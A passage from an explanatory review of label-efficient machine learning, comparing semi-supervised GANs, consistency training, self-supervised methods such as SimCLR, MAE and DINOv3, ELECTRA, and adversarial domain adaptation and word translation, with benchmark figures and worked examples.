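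The same plots showed two weaknesses. Some generated points land where real data are dense, and the discriminator then wrongly rejects real examples there. The generator can also collapse to a few points whose average matches that of the real data, leaving most of the gaps empty. Dai and colleagues also saw this collapse on real photographs, which was one reason they designed their "bad GAN" to generate varied and unrealistic examples.

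### Other GANs on the same tests

*Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks* (Springenberg, 2015) introduced CatGAN, an earlier design with no "generated" class. The classifier learns to be confident about each real image, to use all the classes about equally often, and to be unsure about generated images. The generator learns to produce images that the classifier will classify confidently. With 100 labels on MNIST, the error was 1.4%, compared with 10.8% without the generator.

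Springenberg also trained a version of CatGAN without labels, which sorted the digits into 20 groups. He then used 100 labelled digits only to decide which digit each group stood for, and got 4.3% error. This is close to the two-ring example from the theory. CatGAN found the object photographs in CIFAR-10 much harder, with 19.6% error using 4,000 labels and 9.4% using all of them, so hiding 92% of the labels roughly doubled the error.

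Odena (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the extra "generated" class independently of Salimans and colleagues. He hoped for a feedback loop in which the generator, discriminator and classifier would keep improving one another. For comparison, he trained the same network without updating the generator. On MNIST, the full system was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with 25 labels and 3.3 points more accurate with 100, but 0.1 points less accurate with 1,000. With 50 labels it scored 88.3%, close to the 89.5% that the comparison network reached with 100, so the loop saved a little under half the labels at that level. His error with 100 labels was far higher than in the other GAN experiments, perhaps because his algorithm, as printed, trains on labelled and generated images and has no step for unlabelled ones.

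In Triple GAN (*Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2017), the discriminator receives pairs of an image and a label, and tries to distinguish genuine labelled examples from the generator's pairs and from real images labelled by a separate classifier. *Structured Generative Adversarial Networks* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) splits the generator's input into a class and a code for everything else, such as slant or colour. Two additional networks have to recover the class and the code from the generated image, which discourages the generator from mixing them up. With only 20 MNIST labels, average error was 4.8% for Triple GAN and 4.0% for the structured GAN, against 16.8% for feature matching, although the standard deviations for the two newer designs were as large as their averages.

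The table gives test errors in percent at equal label counts.

| Method | Source | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder network (not a GAN) | Comparison in Salimans and colleagues | 1.06 | – | 20.40 |
| CatGAN | Springenberg | 1.39 | – | 19.58 |
| Extra class, ordinary generator | Odena | 7.2 | – | – |
| Extra class, feature matching | Salimans and colleagues | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.63 |
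| Triple GAN | *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets* | 0.91 | 5.77 | 16.99 |
| Structured GAN | Deng and colleagues | 0.89 | 5.73 | 17.26 |
| "Bad GAN" | Dai and colleagues | 0.80 | 4.25 | 14.41 |

The order of the last four rows is uncertain. Deng and colleagues list Triple GAN's error on CIFAR-10 as 18.82%, not 16.99%, and whether their own method beats it depends on which figure is right. Dai and colleagues re-ran plain feature matching with two changes to the training, extra noise and a different form of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). These changes alone lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 18.6% to 16.1%, which is more than half of the improvement that a reader of the table might attribute to the bad generator. Triple GAN and the bad GAN are based on opposite theories of what a generator should produce, but when Li and colleagues later ran both with the same generator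 and classifier networks, the errors at these label counts were nearly the same. Triple GAN got 17.2% and the bad GAN 17.1% on CIFAR-10, and both got 4.7% on SVHN.

The generator's contribution also varied by dataset. Without its generator and discriminator, Triple GAN's classifier had more than 10% error on SVHN, compared with 5.8% for the full system. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 17.7% and 17.0%. The researchers attributed the smaller improvement to CIFAR-10's greater complexity, which they said made their generator worse.

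### Rivals without a generator, and an audit

By 2018 the strongest few-label methods had no generator. Most of them used consistency training, which assumes that a small change to an image shouldn't change its class. The simplest version, the Π-model, passes an unlabelled image through the network twice with different random shifts and noise. If the two outputs are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), the squared difference is 0.08, and training reduces it without needing the correct label. A refinement called mean teacher gets a steadier target by computing one of the outputs with a running average of the network's past parameters. Virtual adversarial training involves only one network, despite its name. It replaces the random change with the tiny change that would alter the output most, which the program calculates from the network.

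Pseudo-labelling is simpler still. When the classifier gives a class a probability above a threshold, such as 0.95, that class becomes the image's label for training. The classifier then learns from its own predictions, so its confident mistakes become wrong labels.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, checked how much of the progress would hold up in fairer tests. They didn't test any GAN, but the GAN experiments used the same design and many of the same practices. They rebuilt each method on one standard network and gave it 1,000 trials to find good settings, the same number they gave the baseline, which used only the labelled images.

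Unlabelled images still reduced error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 20.3% for the tuned baseline, 17.8% for pseudo-labelling, 15.9% for mean teacher, and 13.1% for virtual adversarial training with a term that rewards confident answers. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the best method reduced the error from 12.8% to 5.4%.

But the gains were smaller than earlier papers had reported. In one of those papers, the Π-model cut CIFAR-10 error from 34.9% to 12.4%, a gain of 22.5 points. In the audit, it cut error from 20.3% to 16.4%, a gain of 3.9 points. Most of the difference came from the baseline, whose error fell by more than 14 points with proper tuning. The rest came from the Π-model, which did worse in the audit, possibly because the standard network was only about half the size of the original.

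Oliver and colleagues then tried to match the semi-supervised methods without any unlabelled images. A larger network with strong safeguards against overfitting reached 13.4% error on the same 4,000 labels, lower than any GAN in the table. They acknowledged that comparing different networks is unfair, but argued that a difference of a few percentage points between two papers could easily come from the network rather than the learning method.

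The unlabelled data in these benchmarks was also unrealistic. Hiding labels in a finished dataset guarantees that every unlabelled image belongs to one of the classes, but someone building a recogniser for ten people's faces would probably collect unlabelled pictures of strangers too. To imitate this, the team trained classifiers on six kinds of animal, with 400 labels for each, and drew the unlabelled images from four CIFAR-10 classes, varying how many of the four were among the six. When enough of the unlabelled images came from other classes, the classifiers did worse than they did with no unlabelled images. Re-tuning the settings for this test, which the team didn't do, might have reduced the damage. GANs with an extra class seem to have the same problem, since their loss assumes that every real unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. Training on an unlabelled photograph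 of a lorry would raise the score of whichever animal it most resembled.

More unlabelled data of the right kind also had limited value. SVHN comes with 531,131 additional images, but every method's performance levelled off at around 80,000, and pseudo-labelling and the Π-model did slightly worse as the number of images grew.

### Labels that the count leaves out

The audit also found that researchers use uncounted labels to choose settings such as the step size. They compare errors on a validation set, a collection of labelled images held back for this purpose. SVHN's standard validation set has about 7,000 images, so an experiment "with 1,000 labels" may use seven times as many to choose its settings. Anyone who had those extra labels in practice would train on them. Researchers also used validation images to choose settings for the Triple GAN experiments, and MNIST's validation set has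 10,000 labelled digits, a hundred times the headline figure of 100.

Small validation sets are a poor substitute. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of images needed to be 95% sure that a measured error is within one percentage point of the true one:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

This is a cautious bound, so Oliver and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They used ten random validation sets of various sizes to evaluate classifiers trained on 1,000 SVHN labels. With 100 validation images, a tenth as many as the training labels, they couldn't tell the methods apart, even when they tested every method on the same images.

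A GAN trained with 100 labels classified digits with less than 1% error, but finding the settings that made it work took more than those 100 labels. A user without the extra labelled data might have chosen worse settings. This weakens the main claims about labels but doesn't overturn them. The problem is most serious for methods that are sensitive to their settings, and Li and colleagues found that the bad GAN's accuracy depended heavily on the number of images in each training batch.

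### From generators to altered copies

Two later methods combined consistency training with guessed labels. *MixMatch* (2019) uses the current network's predictions on altered copies of each unlabelled image to produce a guessed label for it. It then blends pairs of examples and their labels. For example, blending 70% of an image labelled "cat" with 30% of an unlabelled image whose guessed label is "dog" gives a new training image with the target "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The loss has one term for the labelled batch and another for the squared difference between the guessed labels and the network's predictions.

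*FixMatch* (2020) uses a simpler method. The program makes two copies of an unlabelled image, one slightly altered, for instance by flipping or shifting it, and one heavily distorted. If the network is confident about the first copy, its answer becomes the label for the second. A network that recognises a clear picture of a frog can then learn to recognise a badly distorted one. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, explains the assumption that the prediction on the slightly altered copy is more likely to be right, so it is used to correct the prediction on the distorted copy and not the reverse.

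The survey reports that FixMatch did better than MixMatch. *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that methods without a generator had often outperformed generative ones that used a comparable classifier. The paper adds an updated Triple GAN to a mean-teacher classifier and measures the error with and without the GAN. The table gives the test errors on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over three runs.

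| Classifier | Labels | Mean teacher alone | With the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 layers, no altered copies | 1,000 | 28.34 | 18.19 |
| 13 layers, no altered copies | 4,000 | 16.37 | 12.41 |
| 13 layers, altered copies | 1,000 | 25.14 | 15.00 |
| 13 layers, altered copies | 4,000 | 13.18 | 10.01 |
| 26 layers, altered copies | 1,000 | 9.64 | 8.41 |
| 26 layers, altered copies | 4,000 | 6.61 | 6.54 |

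With the smaller network, generated images more than halved the number of labels needed to reach 15.0% error. Using altered copies, the GAN reached that level with 1,000 labels, while the mean teacher alone still had 18.1% error with 2,000. With the larger network and 4,000 labels, the GAN reduced error by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers called the larger-network results preliminary and concluded that their generator could not improve a classifier that was already this accurate. They expected a better GAN to help.

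The generator helped weak classifiers most, and its contribution nearly disappeared once the classifier had improved by other means. This is a problem for the idea that a generator and classifier can keep improving each other. Altered copies of existing examples also take less computation to produce than generated examples, because they don't require training a second network.

Researchers still publish new GAN classifiers. In *Applications and Effect Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Hu, Zeng and Tian (2025) trained a generator, discriminator and classifier together on MNIST and SVHN and reported 91.4% accuracy with 10% of the labels. They do not specify which dataset this figure is for, but 10% means at least 6,000 labels on either one. Nine years earlier, Salimans and colleagues reached 91.9% on SVHN with 1,000 labels and 99.1% on MNIST with 100.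 Hu and colleagues compared their method with an older type of semi-supervised GAN that scored only 76.4%, so their reported improvement seems to be another that depends on a weak baseline.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning a pretrained network is another way to manage with few labels. Oliver and colleagues trained their standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and then fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10. The error was 12.1%, lower than any semi-supervised method had achieved with that network, even though they used none of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and did no special tuning.

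ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many kinds of object, so the team repeated the test after removing the 252 ImageNet categories that resembled a CIFAR-10 class. The error rose only to 12.9%, still about level with the best semi-supervised result. The same approach did not give convincing results on SVHN, probably because photographs of animals and objects have too little in common with house numbers.

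In this experiment, people had already labelled the ImageNet pictures used for pretraining, so most of the labelling was done for an earlier task. Pretraining reduces the labels needed for each new task, and the saving grows as more tasks reuse the same network. Pretraining without labels would reduce the total number of labels as well as the number for each new task, if the resulting features were good enough.

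Current image models start from far more data than Oliver and colleagues used. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) tests whether unlabelled images from the new task still help a network pretrained on millions of other images. It concludes that they can, but only with a method designed for such networks. The method it proposes still uses pseudo-labelling and has no generator. Several pretrained networks guess labels for the unlabelled images, the program combines their guesses, and fine-tuning on the combined labels changes only a small share of the parameters.

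## Comparisons of features learned without labels

Pretraining can reduce the total number of labels needed only if a network learns useful features without them. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They train a network on unlabelled images, freeze its parameters, and train a simple classifier on its features. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, using different weights for each, and picks the class with the highest sum. A weighted sum can do little to separate the classes by itself, so high accuracy means that the frozen network already separates them well.

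The standard test uses ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The probe normally trains on all 1.3 million labels, so its accuracy measures how good the features are but doesn't directly measure how many labels they save.

### Features from a GAN

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a set of design rules that made image GANs more stable. The researchers trained a DCGAN on ImageNet pictures without the labels and condensed the outputs of the discriminator's layers into 28,672 numbers per image. A linear classifier trained on these numbers classified 82.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, although the GAN had never trained on CIFAR-10. The best earlier clustering method scored 82.0%.

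Exemplar CNN, a network with no generator, beat both with 84.3% accuracy. It learned by distinguishing heavily distorted copies of one image from distorted copies of others, much like the methods that later overtook GANs. With only 400 labels per class, its lead over DCGAN grew from 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

A discriminator only needs features that help it detect fakes, and these may have little to do with what an image shows. The random numbers given to the generator seemed a more promising source of features. Radford and colleagues found that small changes to these numbers could gradually turn a television in a generated bedroom into a window, and that one direction in the space of inputs corresponded to the pose of a face. But a generator only turns numbers into images, so using the numbers as features for a classifier requires a way to obtain them from an image.

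Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, added a third network, an encoder, which turns an image x into a list of numbers E(x). In their method, BiGAN, the discriminator judges pairs. It receives either a real image with the encoder's numbers for it, or a generated image with the noise that produced it:

V = average of log D(x, E(x)) over real examples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z), z)) over noise z

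The encoder's updates lower V, as the generator's do. The encoder learns to reverse the generator, even though it never processes a generated image during training, because a perfect discriminator could exploit any mismatch. Suppose the encoder turns a photograph of a dog into the numbers z, but the generator turns z into a cat. Only the encoder could then have produced the pair of the dog photograph and z, so the discriminator could identify it with certainty. To prevent this, the generator has to turn z back into the same dog photograph. Donahue and colleagues proved that the two networks reverse each other almost everywhere at the game's best solution, but in their experiments the match was only approximate.

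BiGAN's features gave 31.0% accuracy on ImageNet. *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) raised this to 61.3% with BigBiGAN, which used a much stronger generator and a larger encoder. The best competing method at the time scored 61.0%. Passing a photograph of a dog through the encoder and then the generator often produced a different dog of a similar breed, facing the same way. This suggests that the encoder recorded what the image showed more than its exact pixels.

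Donahue and Simonyan concluded that better image generators lead to better features. In a smaller version of the system, cutting the generator to a third of its capacity lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 43.6%. Changes to the encoder had a larger effect. With the generator unchanged, a different and much wider encoder, trained at a higher learning rate, raised accuracy from 50.8% to about 60%.

### The methods that replaced it

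Seven months later, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which has no generator. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and the network turns each view into a list of numbers. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the training goal as making the two lists from one image similar while making them less similar to the lists from other images. This is contrastive learning. The loss for each view is

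−log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + sum of e^(s/τ) over views of other images) ]

where s₊ is the view's similarity to its partner, s is its similarity to a view of another image, and τ controls how much small differences count. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, two other views have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the loss is 0.37. If the partner's similarity falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69. The task amounts to a multiple-choice question, and the program knows the answer because it made the copies.

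SimCLR scored 76.5% with a linear probe, 15 points above BigBiGAN and level with a standard network, ResNet-50, trained on all the labels. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 per class, SimCLR included the right class in its top five guesses 85.8% of the time. This beat AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on 100 times as many labels, though AlexNet was by then a weak baseline.

The choice of alterations was critical to SimCLR's results, and that choice relies on human knowledge. Recolouring an image encourages the network to ignore colour, which is reasonable for recognising dogs but could make it worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe.

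He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, went back to hiding part of the image. Their method, MAE, divides an image into patches, hides 75% of them at random, and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels. The main network processes only the visible patches and a much smaller one reconstructs the rest, which makes training at least three times faster. MAE's best accuracy on ImageNet was 87.8%, a record for methods that used only ImageNet data. That score isn't comparable with linear-probe scores, because the whole network was fine-tuned on the labels.

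A third approach, self-distillation, trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two process different crops of the same image. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters, as in the mean teacher method, but self-distillation uses no labels. The outputs would match perfectly if both networks gave every image the same output, so training also forces the outputs for a batch of images to spread out.

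This is the method behind Meta's DINO models. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled it up to 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2. They also hid patches from the student and trained it to predict the teacher's features for them, which combines matching views with filling gaps. *PoseBench* (November 2026), which tests how well such networks represent pose, describes no DINO model later than DINOv3.

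The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Training task | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN | Adversarial, with encoder | 31.0% | Donahue and Simonyan |
| BigBiGAN | Adversarial, with encoder | 61.3% | Donahue and Simonyan |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 76.5% | Chen, Kornblith and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 87.3% | Siméoni and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 88.4% | Siméoni and colleagues |
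| PEcore | Matching images to captions | 89.3% | Siméoni and colleagues |

The best network trained on labelled images learned from a collection of 3 to 4 billion and scored 89.5% in a slightly different test. DINOv3 came close to both the label-trained and caption-trained networks without using labels or captions, and did much better than caption-trained networks at tasks that need an answer for every pixel. On the Cityscapes street scenes, a linear classifier using DINOv3's features scored 81.1 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 64.8 for one using features from the best caption-trained network in the comparison. Both classifiers still learned from the Cityscapes labels.

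A model's ImageNet accuracy can rise while it gets worse at other tasks. As DINOv3 trained, its classification accuracy kept improving, but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues added a penalty that kept the similarities between an image's patches close to those computed by an earlier version of the teacher network. This raised the segmentation overlap score on another dataset from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points.

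*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also weak at finding the main object in a picture without labels. In one of its tests, medium-sized versions located the object in only 47.7% and 42.5% of images, respectively, and the paper treats the original DINO's performance as the target for both. Siméoni and colleagues had found that their largest model beat the original, scoring 66.1% against 61.1%. The two tests used different model sizes and procedures, so both results may be right. In the 2026 paper, correcting the features with the network's response to an image of random noise also produced large gains, so the information about objects seems to be present but obscured.

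### Why these tasks were easier to scale

One reason is probably that these methods have no opposing network, so they avoid the circling that can affect GANs. MAE's target, the hidden pixels, never changes. DINO's teacher changes, but it is an average of the student, so the two aren't opposed. Siméoni and colleagues could keep the settings constant for a million steps and continue training as long as the results improved.

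Training a GAN also takes a lot of computation for parts that the probe never uses. BigBiGAN's training produced a generator and a discriminator as well as the encoder. Generating larger images improved the features slightly but slowed training so much that Donahue and Simonyan went back to smaller ones for their final system. MAE reduces computing time by hiding most of each image.

But matching views did not scale automatically. Siméoni and colleagues note that most self-supervised methods had run into trouble with larger networks because training was unstable or the tasks were too simple. Scaling also required more data. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) found that a much larger DINOv2 network was no better than a smaller one when both trained only on ImageNet, even after three times as many training steps.

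These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the adversarial game. BigBiGAN and SimCLR learned from the same collection of images, so extra data doesn't explain the 15-point gap between them, but their networks and training also differed. DINOv3 learned from more than 1,000 times as many images as BigBiGAN, and some of its lead may reflect how much more work researchers put into its approach after 2019.

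### A text model that detects replaced words

Work on text provides a more controlled comparison. The language model BERT learned by predicting hidden words, typically 15% of each passage. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trained a small generator to fill in the hidden words and a larger discriminator to judge whether each word in the result was original. If the generator changes "the pilot landed the plane" to "the pilot parked the plane", the discriminator should mark only "parked" as replaced. If the generator restores "landed", that word counts as original. After training, the researchers discarded the generator and fine-tuned the discriminator on labelled language tasks.

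ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language tests, while BERT scored 82.2 with the same amount of computing. A larger version of ELECTRA matched RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with less than a quarter of the computing. Most of the gain came from training on every word in the passage. When Clark and colleagues trained the discriminator only on the 15% of words that the program had hidden, its score fell to 82.4, almost the same as BERT's.

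ELECTRA resembles a GAN, but its generator learns to predict the correct word rather than to fool the discriminator. Clark and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, using reinforcement learning to reward the generator when the discriminator made mistakes. They had to use reinforcement learning because image GANs learn from the effect of slight changes to pixel values, and the choice of a word can't change slightly. The resulting discriminator still beat BERT but was worse than the ordinary ELECTRA.

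The adversarial generator had two problems. It predicted only 58% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary generator, probably because reinforcement learning is inefficient when there are so many possible words to choose from. It also put most of its probability on a single word in each position, which resembles mode collapse and gave the discriminator little variety to learn from.

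A stronger generator wasn't necessarily better. ELECTRA worked best with a generator a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator. The ELECTRA paper suggests that a larger generator may make the task too hard, or force the discriminator to use its capacity to model the generator instead of the language. Dai and colleagues' work on "bad GANs" had likewise found that the most realistic fakes are not the most useful for training. ELECTRA's test of adversarial training covers one algorithm from 2020, with simplifying assumptions about how the replaced words affect each other, so it doesn't rule out better adversarial methods for text.

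### Fewer labels for making pictures

Self-supervised features can also reduce the number of labels that GANs need. The best image GANs of 2019 relied on labels. Their generators made images of a given class, such as "golden retriever", and their discriminators classified each image by whether it looked real and matched that class. This splits a hard task into 1,000 easier ones, one for each class.

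The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the averages and spread of a trained classifier's features for real and generated images, and a lower FID is better. For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the average and standard deviation are 0.6 and 0.3 for real images but 0.2 and 0.1 for generated ones, the FID is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Unlike feature matching, the FID penalises a generator that matches the average but produces too little variety.

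In *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) rotated ImageNet photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the rotation. This should require the network to recognise the main objects and their shapes, according to *Reducing the Need for Labeled Data in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lučić and Ritter, 2019). The same network also learned to classify objects from a small share of ImageNet's labels. It then guessed labels for the remaining images, and the team used those guesses to train a GAN. In the best version, the discriminator also had to identify rotations.

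BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time, had an FID of 8.4 when trained with all the labels. The new method matched it with 10% of the labels, even though 37% of the predicted labels were wrong. With 2.5% of the labels, or about 32 per class, its FID was 13.6. The team's GANs trained without any labels scored between about 22 and 27. Using 50 clusters of images as classes improved the FID by only about 10%, far less than even a small number of real labels did.

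With 20% of the labels and a better learning rate, the method reached 6.9, well below BigGAN's score. The fully labelled BigGAN was trained without the rotation task or the same tuning, so the lower score doesn't mean that using fewer labels was better.

Image generation without labels has since improved greatly. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) trains one model to generate images and learn features at the same time. It reaches an FID of 5.89 on ImageNet with no labels, outside data or pretrained parts, and 3.47 when features learned in the same training run guide the generation. The lowest FIDs without labels come from systems with pretrained parts, and some of these systems use DINOv2 features. Test conditions vary between papers, so small differences in FID mean little, but the fall from above 20 to below 6 is large enough to be meaningful.

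### Curated images and uncounted labels

A network that learns from ImageNet's pictures without their labels still benefits from human selection, because people chose the dataset's 1,000 categories and gathered photographs to fit them.

DINOv3's training images were also heavily selected. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already been through the platform's moderation. A program grouped these by their DINOv2 features and sampled evenly across the groups, leaving 1.7 billion. The researchers then added ImageNet and images that resembled those in datasets chosen for their relevance to common tasks. A tenth of the training steps used only images from ImageNet, which also supplies the images for the main test.

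In a shorter trial, this mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the raw images. The difference was much larger for identifying plant and animal species, at 87.0% against 70.1%. DINOv2 thus helped to train a better successor, but people designed the sorting procedure, and the trial didn't measure whether using DINOv2 reduced the resources needed for the improvement.

Researchers also used labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which the headline figures do not show. Radford and colleagues reported a result on house numbers with 1,000 labels, but used another 10,000 labelled images to choose their settings. Donahue and Simonyan decided when to stop training BigBiGAN by checking its accuracy on 10,000 labelled photographs. DINOv3's 88.4% score came from the same ImageNet images used to choose the settings for its probe. On a separately collected version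 of the test, DINOv3 scored 81.4% and PEcore 81.6%, so this tuning does not explain why their scores are so close. Even the FID of a generator trained without labels depends on labels, because the classifier used to compute it was trained on labelled photographs.

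## Experiments that carry meaning across without paired examples

The discriminator in an ordinary GAN compares generated examples with real ones, but a discriminator can compare any two collections of data, such as simulated and real photographs or words from two languages. Suppose people have labelled one collection, the source, but not the other, the target. If a network can transform the collections until a discriminator cannot tell them apart, a classifier trained on the source may also work on the target, even if nobody has paired examples in one collection with their counterparts in the other.

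Between 2015 and 2022, researchers applied this idea to photographs, simulated images, translation and speech, and their results sometimes came close to those of methods that used labels. But a discriminator only checks whether two collections look alike, and two collections can look alike even when their meanings don't match.

### Adapting a classifier to new images

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a system with three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses these numbers to predict the image's class, and a discriminator uses them to predict which collection the image came from. Only images from the source collection need class labels.

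The feature extractor has to help the label predictor and hinder the discriminator. To do this, the program reverses the discriminator's training signal before passing it back to the extractor. For each of the extractor's parameters, training moves against this combined slope:

slope of the classification loss − λ × slope of the discriminator's loss

Suppose that raising a parameter lowers the classification loss at a rate of 0.3 and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined slope is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the parameter. The extractor loses some information that helps classify the image, because that information helps even more to identify which collection the image came from. With λ = 0.1, the slope is −0.25, so training raises the parameter. The researchers increased λ from 0 to 1 during training, so the discriminator's unreliable early signals had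 little effect.

The table gives accuracy on target images in percent. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs.

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Source labels only | With the discriminator | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Computer-drawn numbers | SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
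| Computer-drawn road signs | Photographed road signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The result for house numbers is the most impressive, because it closes about 80% of the gap without any labels on real photographs. A program drew the 500,000 source images from computer fonts, so it could label every digit automatically. But Ganin and colleagues used their own knowledge of SVHN to choose by hand how much to vary the colours, positions and blur so that the images would resemble it.

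The method didn't always help. In the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, accuracy was about 25% with or without the discriminator. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, using labelled reviews of one type of product and unlabelled reviews of another. Across twelve pairs of product types, accuracy averaged 76.3% with the discriminator and 76.1% without it.

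### Why matching collections does not match meanings

The method is based on a theorem from 2006, which limits how often a classifier can be wrong on the target. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it states that

target error ≤ source error + distance between the collections + β

The distance measures how well a classifier of the same family could tell the two collections apart. The last term, β, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve across both collections. Adversarial training reduces the distance, and ordinary training reduces the source error. Neither can measure β, because that would require labels from the target.

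Suppose each collection is half cats and half dogs, and the extractor places source cats and target dogs at point A, and source dogs and target cats at point B. Both collections have half their images at each point, so no discriminator can do better than guessing. A classifier that labels A "cat" and B "dog" gets every source image right and every target image wrong. The source error and the distance are both zero, but β is 1, because the source and target errors of any classifier that uses these features add up to 1.

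Different class proportions in the source and target cause errors even without such a swap. If half of the source images but 90% of the target images are cats, and the features match perfectly, a classifier that makes no errors on the source will label half of the target images as cats. At least 40% of its target labels will therefore be wrong. Placing 90% of the target images at the cats' point would be better, but a discriminator would treat that as a mismatch.

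The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a related criticism that a single discriminator aligns whole collections without accounting for the separate groups within them.

Adversarial training probably works when the network starts out partly right. A 7 on a colourful background still resembles a plain 7 more than a plain 3, so the easiest way to merge the collections is to put the 7s together. In all four successful cases in the table, the classifier began with more than half of the target images correct. In the MNIST to SVHN case, it began with only a quarter correct, and most target images may have been closer to the wrong class.

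### Making simulated images look real

A simulator can produce labelled images in any quantity, but a network trained on them may learn details that real images lack. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, introduced SimGAN, which changes the images instead of the features. Its generator, called a refiner, starts from a simulated image x instead of random noise and produces a more realistic version R(x). Training lowers

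−log D(R(x)) + λ × total absolute difference between the pixels of R(x) and x

where D is the discriminator's score. The second term keeps the label valid. Without it, the refiner could turn an eye looking left into a convincing eye looking right, and the discriminator would have no reason to object.

A gaze-estimation experiment with SimGAN used 1.2 million simulated pictures of eyes, whose gaze directions the simulator recorded, and 214,000 unlabelled photographs. A network trained on the raw simulated images was wrong by 11.2 degrees on average, and one trained on images refined by SimGAN was wrong by 7.8 degrees. The best earlier result was 9.9 degrees. People could tell raw simulated images from photographs 81% of the time, but refined ones only 51.7% of the time.

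To check that refining had preserved the labels, the team marked the centre of the pupil by hand in 100 pairs of raw and refined images. The marked centre moved by an average of 1.1 pixels in an eye 55 pixels wide. The discriminator normally trained on older refined images as well as new ones, which stopped the refiner from bringing back faults that the discriminator no longer detected. Without the older images, the gaze error rose to 12.2 degrees, which was worse than with no refining.

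A second experiment, on locating the joints of a hand, gives weaker evidence that refined images can replace labelled real ones. The best network trained on refined images placed joints within five pixels in 83.3% of test images, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on labelled real images. But the first network had three times as many training images, taken from three camera angles. With the smaller set, the network trained on refined images scored 72.4%, slightly below the one trained on real images. The simulated hands were also generated from the pose labels of the real recordings, so this experiment depended on the labels it was supposed to replace. The gaze experiment did not depend on such labels, and Shrivastava and colleagues point out that people find gaze direction hard to label. For such tasks, a simulator may supply better labels than a person could.

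### Translating words without a dictionary

A program can represent each word of a language as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns from the words that appear near that word in text. The embedding for "cat" is then close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "invoice", and the same is roughly true of their Spanish equivalents. If the two languages' sets of embeddings have a similar shape, rotating one set onto the other should place each word near its translation.

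With a dictionary of a few thousand word pairs, a program can calculate the best rotation directly. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) found the rotation without a dictionary. Each embedding had 300 numbers, so the generator was a single 300-by-300 table, which the program kept close to a pure rotation. The discriminator was trained to distinguish rotated source words from target words, and the generator was trained to make them harder to distinguish.

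The result was only roughly right, so a second stage refined it. The program collected pairs of common words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated them as a dictionary, and calculated a new rotation from them. It also corrected for "hubs", words that lie close to a great many others:

score = 2 × similarity of the two words − average similarity of each word to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language

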